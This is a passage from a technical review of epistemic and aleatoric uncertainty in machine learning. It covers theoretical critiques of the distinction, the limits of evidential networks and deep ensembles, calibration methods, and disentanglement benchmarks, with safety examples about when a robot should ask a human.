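2. By Bayes' rule, the data therefore leave the weights of the two hypotheses at ½ each, for every n. The forecast for the trick coin stays at 50%, and the total uncertainty at one bit.
3. Under either hypothesis, the trick coin's result is certain. The average entropy of the two forecasts is 0, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty.
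4. Mutual information is the total minus the aleatoric part, which is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for every n.

The measure and the definition can't both be right in this case. The measure counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, but none of it fits the definition, because no amount of training data reduces it. If there are only two kinds, the uncertainty would have to be aleatoric, but step 3 shows that the aleatoric part is zero.

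A single look at the trick coin would remove the whole bit. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of collecting data, and divides it into three kinds:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts.
- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source.
- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source.

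One could defend the definition by saying that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this gives up the original definition and accepts that reducibility depends on the source of data. The defence also doesn't match how researchers use the idea. They check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did with quarters and halves of a dataset. At least one popular estimator has this decline built into its formula, so its estimate would fall as the learner saw more tosses of the fair coin, even though the learner knew no more about the trick coin.

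This is a single-author preprint, but the central proof is short enough to check by hand. Young credits earlier writers, including Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, with versions of the underlying idea. The preprint's contribution is to derive a contradiction in a specific case, which goes further than complaining that the language is vague.

#### When informative examples are rare

The contradiction is exact only if the training data contain nothing from region 1. If even a tiny share of the data comes from region 1, the uncertainty eventually disappears and the definition is formally correct again, so Young also calculates how long that takes.

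In this version, labels in region 1 match the hidden bit 90% of the time, like a coin with a heavy bias in an unknown direction. The learner starts with 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty. One label from region 1 cuts this to 0.211 bits on average. If a fraction η of the training examples come from region 1 and a fraction ε of the labels there are wrong, then at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains, on average, as long as the number of examples n satisfies:

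n × η × (1 − 2ε)² ≤ ½

With one informative example in 10,000 and 10% noise, this holds for up to 7,812 examples. The bound is cautious, since a set of 7,800 examples has a 46% chance of containing none from region 1. In that case the learner has made no progress, so on average at least 46% of the epistemic uncertainty must remain. If only one example in a million is informative, the same bound holds for up to 781,250 examples. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore see no improvement, even though enough of the same data would, in theory, settle the question.

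More data can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose two fair coins lie covered on a table, and the learner has to predict the second. The hidden fact is how the first one landed. Knowing it would not help, so the learner's one bit of uncertainty about the second coin is all aleatoric. A light then shows whether the two coins match. The learner still can't predict the second coin, but knowing the first would now reveal it, so the whole bit has become epistemic. Young also finds a smaller increase in a simulation where the hidden fact affects only inputs outside the training range. As the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32, epistemic uncertainty about a point just outside that range rose by about a quarter.

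#### Consequences for the safety proposals

Suppose a warehouse robot has driven only on dry floors, and its brakes either hold on ice or fail completely. Driving on dry floors gives it no information about which is true. An engineer who had read the brake specification could tell it in one sentence, so the robot should ask before it drives onto ice. Mutual information correctly supports asking. Under the definition based on training data, the uncertainty would wrongly count as irreducible, and the robot would have no reason to ask. Young's argument therefore strengthens the case for deferral, provided that the designers use mutual information instead of that definition.

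Arguments that rely on exploration are harder to defend. A robot can explore dry floors for years without reducing its uncertainty about ice, and the test that would reduce it might destroy the robot. Methods that expand a safe set step by step rely on data from inside the set being informative about what lies just outside it. In Young's example the data isn't informative, so the robot can never justify its first step onto the ice from its own experience. It needs a specification, a simulator or a supervised test. Active learning has a similar limit. One label from region 1 is enough, and a learner that can choose any input can get it, but a learner that has to choose from a pool of region 0 inputs can't.

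In the novelty detection example, an ideal Bayesian learner would report high epistemic uncertainty about ice because its hypotheses include both brakes that hold and brakes that fail. A learner whose hypotheses did not include brake failure would report none. Young also argues that ordinary ensembles can miss this uncertainty even when it is present. Calibration checks would not reveal the problem, just as they could not distinguish the two bags of coins.

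### Starting from a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing the two categories with a decision-based calculation. The designer first states what the system has to decide and how bad each mistake would be. The system's uncertainty is then the expected loss of its best choice, given its current beliefs.

The familiar measures are special cases of this definition. Squared error gives variance and logarithmic loss gives entropy, as in Franc and Paplham's results on regret. If the system has to name the outcome and loses 1 for a wrong answer, the uncertainty is the chance of being wrong. A designer who has stated the decision therefore doesn't need to choose a measure separately.

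The *expected uncertainty reduction* is how much this quantity would fall, on average, after the system received new data:

expected reduction = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the new data

The expected reduction in loss from more data depends on the loss, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for collecting data. Once a designer has specified all three, the disputed cases have definite answers. Suppose a wrong guess about the trick coin has a loss of 1. Tossing a fair coin any number of times doesn't reduce the expected loss, while tossing the trick coin once reduces it by 0.5. For the learner that can fit only straight lines, more points on the curve don't reduce it. For the chatbot, more training on release dates doesn't reduce it, but asking about the country reduces it by 0.5. These answers don't require deciding which uncertainty is epistemic.

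If the learner updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation, the expected reduction is the value of information. This was 0.4 for asking about the box of old papers and 0.083 for the first pull of arm B.

With an infinite amount of new data, the same formula divides uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. The paper advises against relying on that division in practice, because nobody has infinite data and the division usually depends on how the data are collected. It favours estimating how much a limited amount of data would reduce uncertainty. The system must still predict the new data, usually by simulating them with its own model, and may have to approximate how it would update its beliefs. Errors from the simulation and the approximation are both likely to grow with the amount of data simulated.

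The proposal has an older parallel in earthquake engineering. The National Academies reviewed guidance on seismic hazards that used a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti to support the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The theorem shows how to combine the two into a total, but the reviewers objected that it doesn't show how to separate them in practice or how to make decisions with them. Expected uncertainty reduction addresses the second objection by including the decision in the definition.

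This definition helps deferral most, because it gives the number to compare with the burden of asking. For exploration, it measures the benefit of an experiment but not the danger, because it counts only the loss from the final decision. A crash during data collection doesn't count unless the designer adds it separately.

It helps much less with novelty detection, because a system can be wrong without being uncertain. Suppose the dog-breed website is 99% sure that a cat is a Pomeranian. It estimates a 1% chance that it is wrong, so even a perfect answer from a human can reduce its uncertainty by at most 0.01. Yet that answer would correct a mistake the website was sure to make. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore argues that developers must keep a model's uncertainty separate from its performance and from the noise in the data. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 90%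 chance of heads has an uncertainty of 0.469 bits and an average logarithmic loss of 1.74 bits, while the coin's noise is 1 bit. Only a comparison with real outcomes would show that the forecaster's uncertainty is far too low.

### Keeping the words

Few of the critics want to abolish the terms. Kirchhof and colleagues count roughly one new preprint a day in 2024 with "aleatoric" or "epistemic" in its title or abstract, and agree that the words quickly convey the intention behind a method. They also accept that the distinction is still useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post by the same three researchers, suggests using the plural, aleatoric and epistemic "uncertainties", and always stating exactly what one means. It also recommends looking at the sources of uncertainty or at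 the task an estimate is used for. One survey of language processing lists eleven such sources.

The defence is reasonable for conversation between researchers, but less adequate for a safety requirement that someone has to test. A researcher who hears a colleague suggest that a robot should ask about its epistemic uncertainty understands that it shouldn't bother its owner about coin tosses. As a requirement, "The robot asks when its epistemic uncertainty is high" could mean that its hypotheses disagree, that many hypotheses remain, or that it has seen few similar cases, and a robot could satisfy one version while violating another. "The robot asks its owner whenever her answer would make the robot at least five percentage points less likely to discard papers she needs" specifies the decision, the mistake and the source of information. An engineer can check it against a record of what the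 owner wanted to keep.

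## Why standard training does not yield faithful estimates

Requiring a network to estimate epistemic uncertainty under one precise definition, such as mutual information, is no use if the network can't learn to do it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss on labelled examples, so it will produce correct estimates only if they have a lower loss than incorrect ones. The most common methods often don't meet this condition.

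### Second-order losses

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution, but each training example usually has only one label. The simplest loss scores every probability in the distribution against that label and takes the weighted average. Suppose a network has no information about a coin and gives every bias equal weight. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, its average squared error is 1/3 whichever way the coin lands. If it instead put all its weight on the coin being fair, its squared error would be 1/4 either way, so this loss favors the overconfident answer on every toss.

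Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this kind of loss always favours a distribution with all its weight on one probability. This holds for squared error, logarithmic loss and any other convex loss, whatever the size of the training set. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, the best-scoring learner puts all its weight on a 0.3 chance of heads and so reports no epistemic uncertainty, just as it would after 300 heads in 1,000.

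Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a weight λ. This replaces false certainty with an amount of uncertainty that depends on λ. If a fraction p of the tosses are heads and the loss is logarithmic, the distribution with the lowest penalised loss is a Dirichlet with these two parameters:

1 + p/λ and 1 + (1 − p)/λ

The number of tosses does not appear in the formula. The table shows where the network ends up, even with unlimited data:

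| Penalty weight λ | Parameters for a fair coin | Epistemic part for a fair coin | Forecast for a coin that always lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.202 bits | 67% |
| 0.25 | (3, 3) | 0.110 bits | 83% |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.007 bits | 99% |

An exact Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty before the first toss, 0.058 bits after five heads and five tails, and almost none after a million tosses. The prior counts only once for the whole dataset, so the data eventually outweigh it. The penalised loss applies its penalty to every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the evidence.

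Bengs and colleagues also simulated a fair coin and a coin with a 5% chance of heads, using squared error. They measured the uncertainty of the best second-order distribution on a scale from 0 to 9.97. With λ = 0.00001, it was 0 after ten tosses. With λ = 10, it was 9.96 after ten tosses of the fair coin and still 4.87 after 100,000. The uncertainty fell with more tosses, which is impossible under the formula above. The figures are consistent with a milder loss that applies the penalty once for the whole dataset. Even under that loss, the number of tosses needed to reach a given uncertainty depends on λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 gave the same uncertainty, 6.53, as 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. The results for the two coins were also nearly identical after many tosses, although a Bayesian learner would know the second coin's bias more than twice as precisely as the first's.

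A cleverer loss can't solve the problem as long as each example has one label. Suppose a learner's beliefs about a coin give heads an average chance of m. If it reports a second-order distribution Q, it expects a loss of:

m × loss(Q, heads) + (1 − m) × loss(Q, tails)

The learner's beliefs enter this formula only through m, which is ½ for both the fair coin and the trick coin. Any report that minimizes expected loss for one coin therefore minimizes it for the other. At best, the two correct reports have the same expected loss, and something other than the labels has to determine which one the learner gives.

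Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, claim to prove that if a loss meets either of two conditions, a learner can sometimes get a better expected score by misreporting its beliefs. This claim is too strong for the first condition, which the squared error of the average forecast for a coin meets. Under that loss, no misreport has a better expected score than the truthful report, but every report with the same average does equally well. The tie is enough for their practical conclusion that such losses give a learner no incentive to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every loss. They infer that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which influences how much epistemic uncertainty the learner has.

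Later work on evidential networks supports the same conclusion. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), several analyses, including a 2024 study by Jürgens and others, show that the regularisation setting tightly controls these networks' epistemic estimates. The estimates are then meaningful only relative to one another.

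### Ensembles whose members converge

An ensemble doesn't need a second-order loss, because each member makes ordinary forecasts and the second-order distribution comes from their disagreement. Young argues that this disagreement depends on how training works, and describes two regimes where it goes wrong in different ways.

In the first regime, training has a single best solution. This applies to models trained on many small problems to forecast an answer from each problem's data, including models that learn from examples in their input. Suppose each problem involves a coin with a 90% or 10% chance of heads, and the data never show which. A faithful ensemble would have half its members forecast 0.9 and half 0.1. But a member that always forecasts 0.9 has an average loss of 0.469 bits on half the problems and 3.005 bits on the other half, or 1.74 bits overall. A member that always forecasts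 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore moves every member to 0.5, and the ensemble's forecasts are the same as for a fair coin.

Young tested this ten times on the two-region example with 10% noise, each time using an ensemble of eight small networks. The correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats (0.531 bits). The ensembles' estimate was 0.231 nats near the start of training and 0.00035 nats at the end. The early estimate came from the networks' random starting weights, so it was no more informative than the final one. By the end, each network's forecasts were almost the best possible with the available data, so neither more training nor checking their accuracy would have revealed the problem.

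### Ensembles that keep their starting values

An ordinary deep ensemble, trained once on one dataset, is closer to the second regime, in which many different solutions fit the data. Suppose a warehouse robot predicts its stopping distance in metres as:

a × speed + b × ice

Here "ice" is 0 on a dry floor and 1 on an icy one. If all the training drives were on dry floors, b has no effect on the training error, so gradient descent never changes it. Each member of the ensemble keeps its starting value of b. If the engineers drew the starting values from a distribution with standard deviation α, each member's prediction for an icy floor differs from its prediction for a dry one by a random amount with variance α².

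The right amount of disagreement depends on what the engineers know about ice. If their uncertainty about b has a standard deviation of τ = 1, the epistemic variance due to b should be 1. Starting values with α = 0.1 give a variance of 0.01, and α = 10 gives 100. Engineers normally choose α to make training run smoothly, not to express their beliefs about ice.

Young proves the general result for linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise. The ensemble's variance is α² times a measure of how much of the new input lies in directions the training data don't cover. In a simulation with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the formula's median error was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance was correct only when α happened to equal τ.

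Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty. For the linear model, this is true of the scale of the disagreement but not of its ranking of inputs. If the prior has the same spread in every direction, the correct variance is τ² times the same quantity, so the ensemble ranks unfamiliar inputs correctly for any α. As with distance scores, a correct ranking may be enough to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't show whether a question is worth asking.

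The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose features change during training. Engineers also stop training early and tune the starting scale, so Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two regimes. The disagreement within such an ensemble could then be too low or too high, and no one can tell which from the number alone.

### Bias counted as noise

In networks with a separate noise output, such as Kendall and Gal's, that output learns the average squared distance between the labels and the network's own prediction. Jiménez and colleagues use earlier work by Zhang and others to show what this includes:

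estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (true average − predicted average)²

Suppose the true distance to a wall is 10 metres and the measurements have a noise variance of 1. If the network predicts 12 metres, it learns a noise variance of 1 + 2² = 5. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions don't differ, so the ensemble's estimate is 5 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0 for epistemic. Only 1 of the 5 is noise, and a better model could remove the other 4.

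The straight line fitted to curved data had this problem because its model class was too simple. Jiménez and colleagues argue that large networks have it too, even when they could represent the true function exactly. With limited data, developers have to regularise a network by stopping training early, shrinking its weights or using dropout. These measures make the predictions vary less but increase their bias. The epistemic estimate measures only the variation, so it falls as the bias rises.

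To test this, they ran eight methods on 50, 100 or 500 points generated from a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, where there is a lot. On the left, a deep ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the oscillations, modeled them as noise and gave low estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Extra data made the networks' predictions more similar without removing the error.

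They also wanted to know how much the predictions would vary if the whole process were repeated. They drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each, with different random starts, then measured the variance across all 200 networks. The table compares this reference with the deep ensemble, averaged over the test points:

| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference variance | 0.041 | 0.013 |
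| Ensemble's epistemic variance | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble's average deviation from the true curve | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Error in the ensemble's noise estimate (standard deviation) | 0.235 | 0.122 |

With 100 points, the average deviation of 0.147 squares to 0.022, about three times the ensemble's epistemic variance. That variance was itself only about a sixth of the reference, because all the members of a deep ensemble train on the same data. Their disagreement reflects their random starts, not how the predictions would change with a different sample. Giving each member its own resampled 60% of the data did not help. With 500 points, an evidential network for predicting quantities estimated the noise less accurately than every other method except one Bayesian approximation. The evidential network's error grew from 0.751 to 0.967 as the data increased from 100 to 500 points, while the true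 noise never exceeded 1.

In a second experiment, Jiménez and colleagues divided records of about 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate sets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The variance across all 500 networks averaged about 0.013, of which random starts accounted for about 0.010. The variance estimate from a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data was 0.008. This estimate was below the 500-network variance for most trips, though the paper gives the share as 70% in one place and 80% in another.

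The taxi data support the claim about bias much less strongly. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, only 0.0004 away from the value the researchers treated as true, although the gap was larger where the predictions were worse. But that "true" value came from five similar networks trained on all the data. Any mistake those networks shared with the ensemble would count as noise in both figures, so the comparison could miss the bias it was meant to detect.

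Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical systems to check for bias separately and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. The first recommendation is sound, but the second isn't safe in general. In their experiment with 100 points, three Bayesian approximations gave higher epistemic variance than the reference, two of them by a factor of 50 or more. An ensemble whose starting weights vary too much can also overstate the reducible uncertainty. A robot that treated such an estimate as a lower bound might keep asking its owner questions of little value.

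### Randomised prior functions

If an ensemble's disagreement about ice comes from its random starting values, engineers can choose those values deliberately. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a version of this called *randomised prior functions*. Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks, one trained as usual and one with fixed random weights. Where there are data, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one, so the members agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't teach it to compensate, so the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ.

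For the warehouse robot, each ensemble member would get a fixed random contribution to b with a standard deviation of τ, plus a trainable contribution that starts near 0. Training on dry floors changes neither, so the members' predictions for ice have the correct variance of 1. After enough drives on ice, the trainable contributions cancel the differences between the fixed ones, and the variance disappears. According to Young, the literature on this method shows that ensemble members become samples from the Bayesian posterior if their starting functions come from the prior and training stays anchored to them.

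This method replaces an accidental setting with a stated assumption that an engineer can question and revise. Someone still has to decide how much ice might matter, and for a large network that means choosing random functions whose typical behaviour matches what people believe about the task. The method would probably fail in Young's first regime, because training covers the inputs in question. The trainable part of each member can cancel its random part there, so every member would still forecast 0.5. The method also doesn't remove a bias that all the trainable networks share.

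### Two labels for the same input

The argument against second-order losses assumed one label per example. A second, independent label for the same input removes that assumption. Suppose a developer tosses every coin twice, and the model has to forecast both results together. A model that believes the coins are fair gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of ¼. One that believes they are trick coins gives ½ to two heads and ½ to two tails. Their average logarithmic losses, in bits, are:

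| Model's belief | One toss, fair coins | One toss, trick coins | Two tosses, fair coins | Two tosses, trick coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins are fair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coins are trick coins | 1 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

The two beliefs tie on both kinds of coin when each coin is tossed once, but with two tosses each belief gets the best score on the coins it describes. The second belief has an infinite loss on fair coins because it rules out a head followed by a tail, which happens to a quarter of them. The second toss thus provides the incentive that single labels could not, which is why the method of Johnson and colleagues, in which a model sees one answer before it predicts another, can detect missing knowledge.

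Paired labels also reveal bias. In the wall example, the noise variance is 1, so the average squared difference between two independent measurements is 2, and half of that is the noise variance. The network's average squared error is 5, so the remaining 4 must come from its own mistake. This calculation doesn't use the network's noise output or an ensemble.

The two labels have to be independent given the input. If an annotator copies the first label, the labels always agree, and a fair coin looks exactly like a trick coin. The estimated epistemic variance is then 0.25 instead of 0. Two doctors with the same mistaken training cause a similar problem, because their agreement suggests that the answer is knowable and that their labels are correct.

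Many safety-relevant outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a traffic accident, happen only once, so there is no second label. Bengs and colleagues point out that most learning tasks provide at most one observation per input, and that learners usually compensate by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Neighbouring inputs are a poor substitute for a second label. If a developer pairs each trick coin with a different coin from the same bag, the two results agree only half the time, so the coins look fair.

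Repeated labels are easier to get when several people can judge the same photograph or a simulator can restart from the same state. They still describe only the inputs that someone labelled, so the robot would learn nothing about ice from paired drives on dry floors.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues use repeated labels to test and correct a second-order distribution. Their standard, *higher-order calibration*, extends ordinary calibration from outcomes to probabilities. Suppose a model gives 1,000 coins the same second-order distribution, with half the weight on a 0.9 chance of heads and half on 0.1. Ordinary calibration requires about 500 heads from one toss of each coin. Higher-order calibration requires about 500 of the coins to have a 0.9 chance of heads and the rest a 0.1 chance. If all the coins were fair, the model would meet the first requirement but not the second.

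If the model passes, its aleatoric estimate of 0.469 bits is correct on average for the coins in the group. This connects the estimate to something outside the model, which the entropy decomposition alone doesn't do. The guarantee is only for the group's average, so the model can pass on a group of very different coins while its estimate is wrong for many of them.

The number of labels per input limits how much a developer can check. Tossing each coin twice shows how often the two results agree, which is 82% of the time for the group above. A group with 32% two-headed coins, 32% two-tailed coins and 36% fair coins also has 82% agreement. Both groups have an aleatoric variance of 0.09, but the average entropy is 0.469 bits in the first and 0.36 bits in the second. A third toss doesn't distinguish them, because all three results agree 73% of the time in both groups. With four tosses, all the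 results agree 65.6% of the time in the first group and 68.5% in the second. Two labels per input are therefore enough to check a split by variance, but a split by entropy may need more.

### Joint calibration

When each input has only one label, developers can still adjust an existing ensemble. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, adjusts the confidence of all the averaged forecasts by a single factor, so it can't correct an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses two factors, one for the noise each member estimates and one for the disagreement between members.

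Both factors act on the members' raw scores before the softmax. With two classes, each score amounts to a log-odds, and 0 means 50%. The first factor divides all the scores, which moves every member towards or away from 50%. The second multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble's average score. Suppose two members have scores of 2 and 2 for one photograph, and 4 and 0 for another:

| Members' scores | Average forecast before | Scores after doubling the distances | Average forecast after |
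|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 88% | 2 and 2 | 88% |
| 4 and 0 | 74% | 6 and −2 | 56% |

Doubling the distances makes the ensemble less confident only where its members disagree. A developer tries many combinations of the two factors on held-out examples and keeps the one that gives the averaged forecasts the lowest logarithmic loss. The search takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and doesn't require retraining the networks.

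Heiss and colleagues tested the method on images and on six text-classification tasks. For each text task, they used a full and a reduced training set, with ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. The method reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also allowed an ensemble to list up to 20% fewer labels while still almost always including the correct one. An adjusted ensemble of 5 sometimes outperformed a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, which takes about ten times as much computation to run. Heiss and colleagues describe the paper as a preliminary version of an ongoing project.

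These results show better forecasts, which is what the loss measures, but they only indirectly support the split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If two ensemble members have scores of 2.2 and −2.2, their forecasts are 90% and 10%. Halving the scores' distances from their mean changes the forecasts to 75% and 25%, which reduces the epistemic part from 0.531 to 0.189 bits. The average forecast stays at 50%, so the loss on a single label does not change. The right scaling factor for such inputs therefore has to be inferred from other inputs, where disagreement affects the average.

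Heiss and colleagues also found that, with the ensembles of 50, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks when the training set was ten times larger, while the aleatoric part showed no consistent fall. The usual definition predicts this result, but ensemble members would also disagree less as the data grew if they were converging on the same mistake.

The method can only scale up existing disagreement between an ensemble's members. It would help an ensemble that disagrees too little about ice, provided the held-out examples include inputs with similar disagreement and known answers. If every member predicts 12 metres to a wall 10 metres away, the method has no disagreement to scale up.

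## What tests on image and language models show

The entropy formula produces an epistemic and an aleatoric estimate from any set of forecasts, even if the estimates don't measure those two kinds of uncertainty. The goal is *disentanglement*, where each estimate responds to only one kind. To test for it, researchers need an independent measure of how much of each kind an input has. They have asked several people to label the same image, changed the training data in controlled ways, generated outcomes from a known process, and counted how often facts appear in an encyclopaedia. All of these measures have weaknesses, and whether the estimates appear disentangled depends partly on which measure researchers use.

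### Nineteen methods on two image collections

In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues built what they describe as the first benchmark of disentanglement. They reimplemented 19 methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential networks, the Mahalanobis method and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), with an ordinary softmax network as the baseline. They tested 18 of them on ImageNet and all 19 on CIFAR-10.

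They measured aleatoric uncertainty by how much people disagreed. Several annotators had labelled each test image, and the entropy of their labels served as the true value.

Epistemic uncertainty was harder to measure. Ideally, the researchers would have retrained each model on fresh datasets and measured how much its predictions changed, but this was impractical, so they used novelty detection instead. Half the test images were ordinary, and the other half had artificial corruptions of strength two on a scale of five, enough to lower accuracy on ImageNet by 27%. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for the corrupted half.

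Twelve of the methods produce a set or distribution of forecasts, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The researchers compared the two parts by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Splitting the uncertainty with Bregman divergences instead gave similar results.

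Correlations this high make the split almost useless for choosing what to ask about. Suppose a system asks a human about the half of its images with the highest epistemic estimates. The table shows how many of these images would also be in the top half by aleatoric estimate, if the two estimates together follow a bell-shaped distribution:

| Rank correlation | Share also in the top half by aleatoric estimate |
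|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 55% |
| 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.78 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

At 0.99, the system would ask about nearly the same images if it used the aleatoric estimate, or simply the total.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each estimate on the task meant for the other. The epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between annotators well. The aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, so a monitor designed according to the theory would usually use the worse of its two estimates to detect them. The *shallow ensemble*, a single network with several output layers, was the best of the twelve at detecting corrupted images on ImageNet when the researchers chose the most successful of up to fourteen ways to turn its forecasts into a score. But with mutual information, the score that the theory recommends, it did no better than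 the ordinary softmax network.

### How much correlation is unavoidable

Even perfect estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would be somewhat correlated. ImageNet contains relatively few training images similar to the ambiguous ones, so a model should lack knowledge about the same images that people find hard to label. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by correlating annotators' disagreement with each model's epistemic estimate. The highest value was 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, both far below the correlations between the models' epistemic and aleatoric estimates. They conclude that the decomposition formulas cause the rest of the correlation.

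The figure of 0.45 is weaker evidence than it looks. On ImageNet, almost every method's best estimate of aleatoric uncertainty correlated with the annotators' disagreement at only 0.37 to 0.46. If a model's epistemic estimate were a copy of its aleatoric estimate, its correlation with that disagreement would fall in the same range. A value of 0.45 could therefore come from the entanglement that the benchmark is meant to detect. The figure could also be too low, because annotators' votes are a noisy measure of ambiguity.

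A better argument that the correlation is avoidable is that two of the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The first, the Mahalanobis distance, was the best of all the scores at detecting corrupted images on ImageNet and had no correlation with disagreement between annotators. The second, the uncertainty of the ordinary softmax network, tracked that disagreement about as well as most other methods did. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that it helps to measure the two kinds of uncertainty at different points in the network, whereas the entropy formula derives both from the same outputs.

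However, the Mahalanobis method had an advantage over the others because its last step fits a detector to a mixture of ordinary and corrupted images, and the researchers used corruptions of strength two, the same as in the test. At strength three, the deep and shallow ensembles overtook it, and at strengths four and five it did worse than the ordinary softmax network. DDU, which also measures density in feature space but had no corrupted examples to learn from, came last on ImageNet at strength two, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The pair of scores is therefore good evidence that developers can separate ambiguity from a kind of novelty they have prepared for, but much weaker evidence that they can separate it from novelty they haven't anticipated.

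Manchingal reports that on CIFAR-10, entropy is closely linked to a model's confidence, while *non-specificity*, a measure of how imprecise a set of plausible forecasts is, has almost no correlation with confidence. Non-specificity could therefore be a separate signal, but low correlation is not enough to show that it is useful, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with confidence. A developer would still have to show that non-specificity rises when the model lacks knowledge.

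A method's rank on one dataset also poorly predicted its rank on the other. The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.37 for detecting corrupted images and 0.08 for predicting annotators' disagreement.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Earlier studies had judged the split mainly by looking at plots. Mucsányi and colleagues count a 2022 paper by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori among them. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024), which Valdenegro-Toro co-wrote, credits the 2022 paper and others with revealing problems in disentanglement.

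De Jong and colleagues object to using the correlation between the two estimates to test how well a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a collection's rare breeds appear in its worst photographs, correct estimates of both kinds will be high for the same images, and a method that gave uncorrelated estimates would be wrong. De Jong and colleagues also point out that total uncertainty rises when either kind does, so it passes any test that checks only whether an estimate rises when it should. A better test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks that the estimate of the other stays the same.

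They did this in two experiments:

- They trained models on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the data grow, and aleatoric uncertainty should stay constant.
- They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise with the noise, and epistemic uncertainty should stay roughly constant.

The experiments covered two image collections, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. Each used four ways of producing a set of forecasts and two ways of splitting the uncertainty. One split used the entropy formula, and the other followed Kendall and Gal in having the network estimate the noise in its own raw scores. Neither fully separated the two kinds of uncertainty. With the Kendall and Gal method, the epistemic estimate rose with the label noise, with a correlation above 0.725. With the entropy formula, the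 epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady under noise, but the aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of data, with a correlation of about 0.6. The deep ensemble with the entropy formula was the best combination overall.

De Jong and colleagues then trained a deep ensemble on ImageNet from scratch. Its epistemic estimate passed both tests, but its aleatoric estimate was still not independent of epistemic uncertainty. This result is much more encouraging for deferral than the earlier benchmark, because a system that defers only when it lacks knowledge can use the epistemic estimate and ignore the faulty aleatoric one.

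Two differences between the studies help explain their different verdicts. First, Mucsányi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on ImageNet, and de Jong and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behave differently from models that start from random weights. Second, de Jong and colleagues changed the whole training set and tracked the average estimate, while Mucsányi and colleagues compared the ranking of individual images. An ensemble's average disagreement can fall as the data grow, as it should, even if the ensemble disagrees most about the wrong images. Choosing which image to ask about requires a correct ranking.

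The studies also disagree on how aleatoric estimates change with more training data. An estimate of noise should not depend on the size of the training set, but in both studies it did. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.103 and then to 0.084. De Jong and colleagues found that aleatoric estimates usually rose with more data. Training time may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller sets, because a network trained too briefly underfits and tends to make vague predictions.

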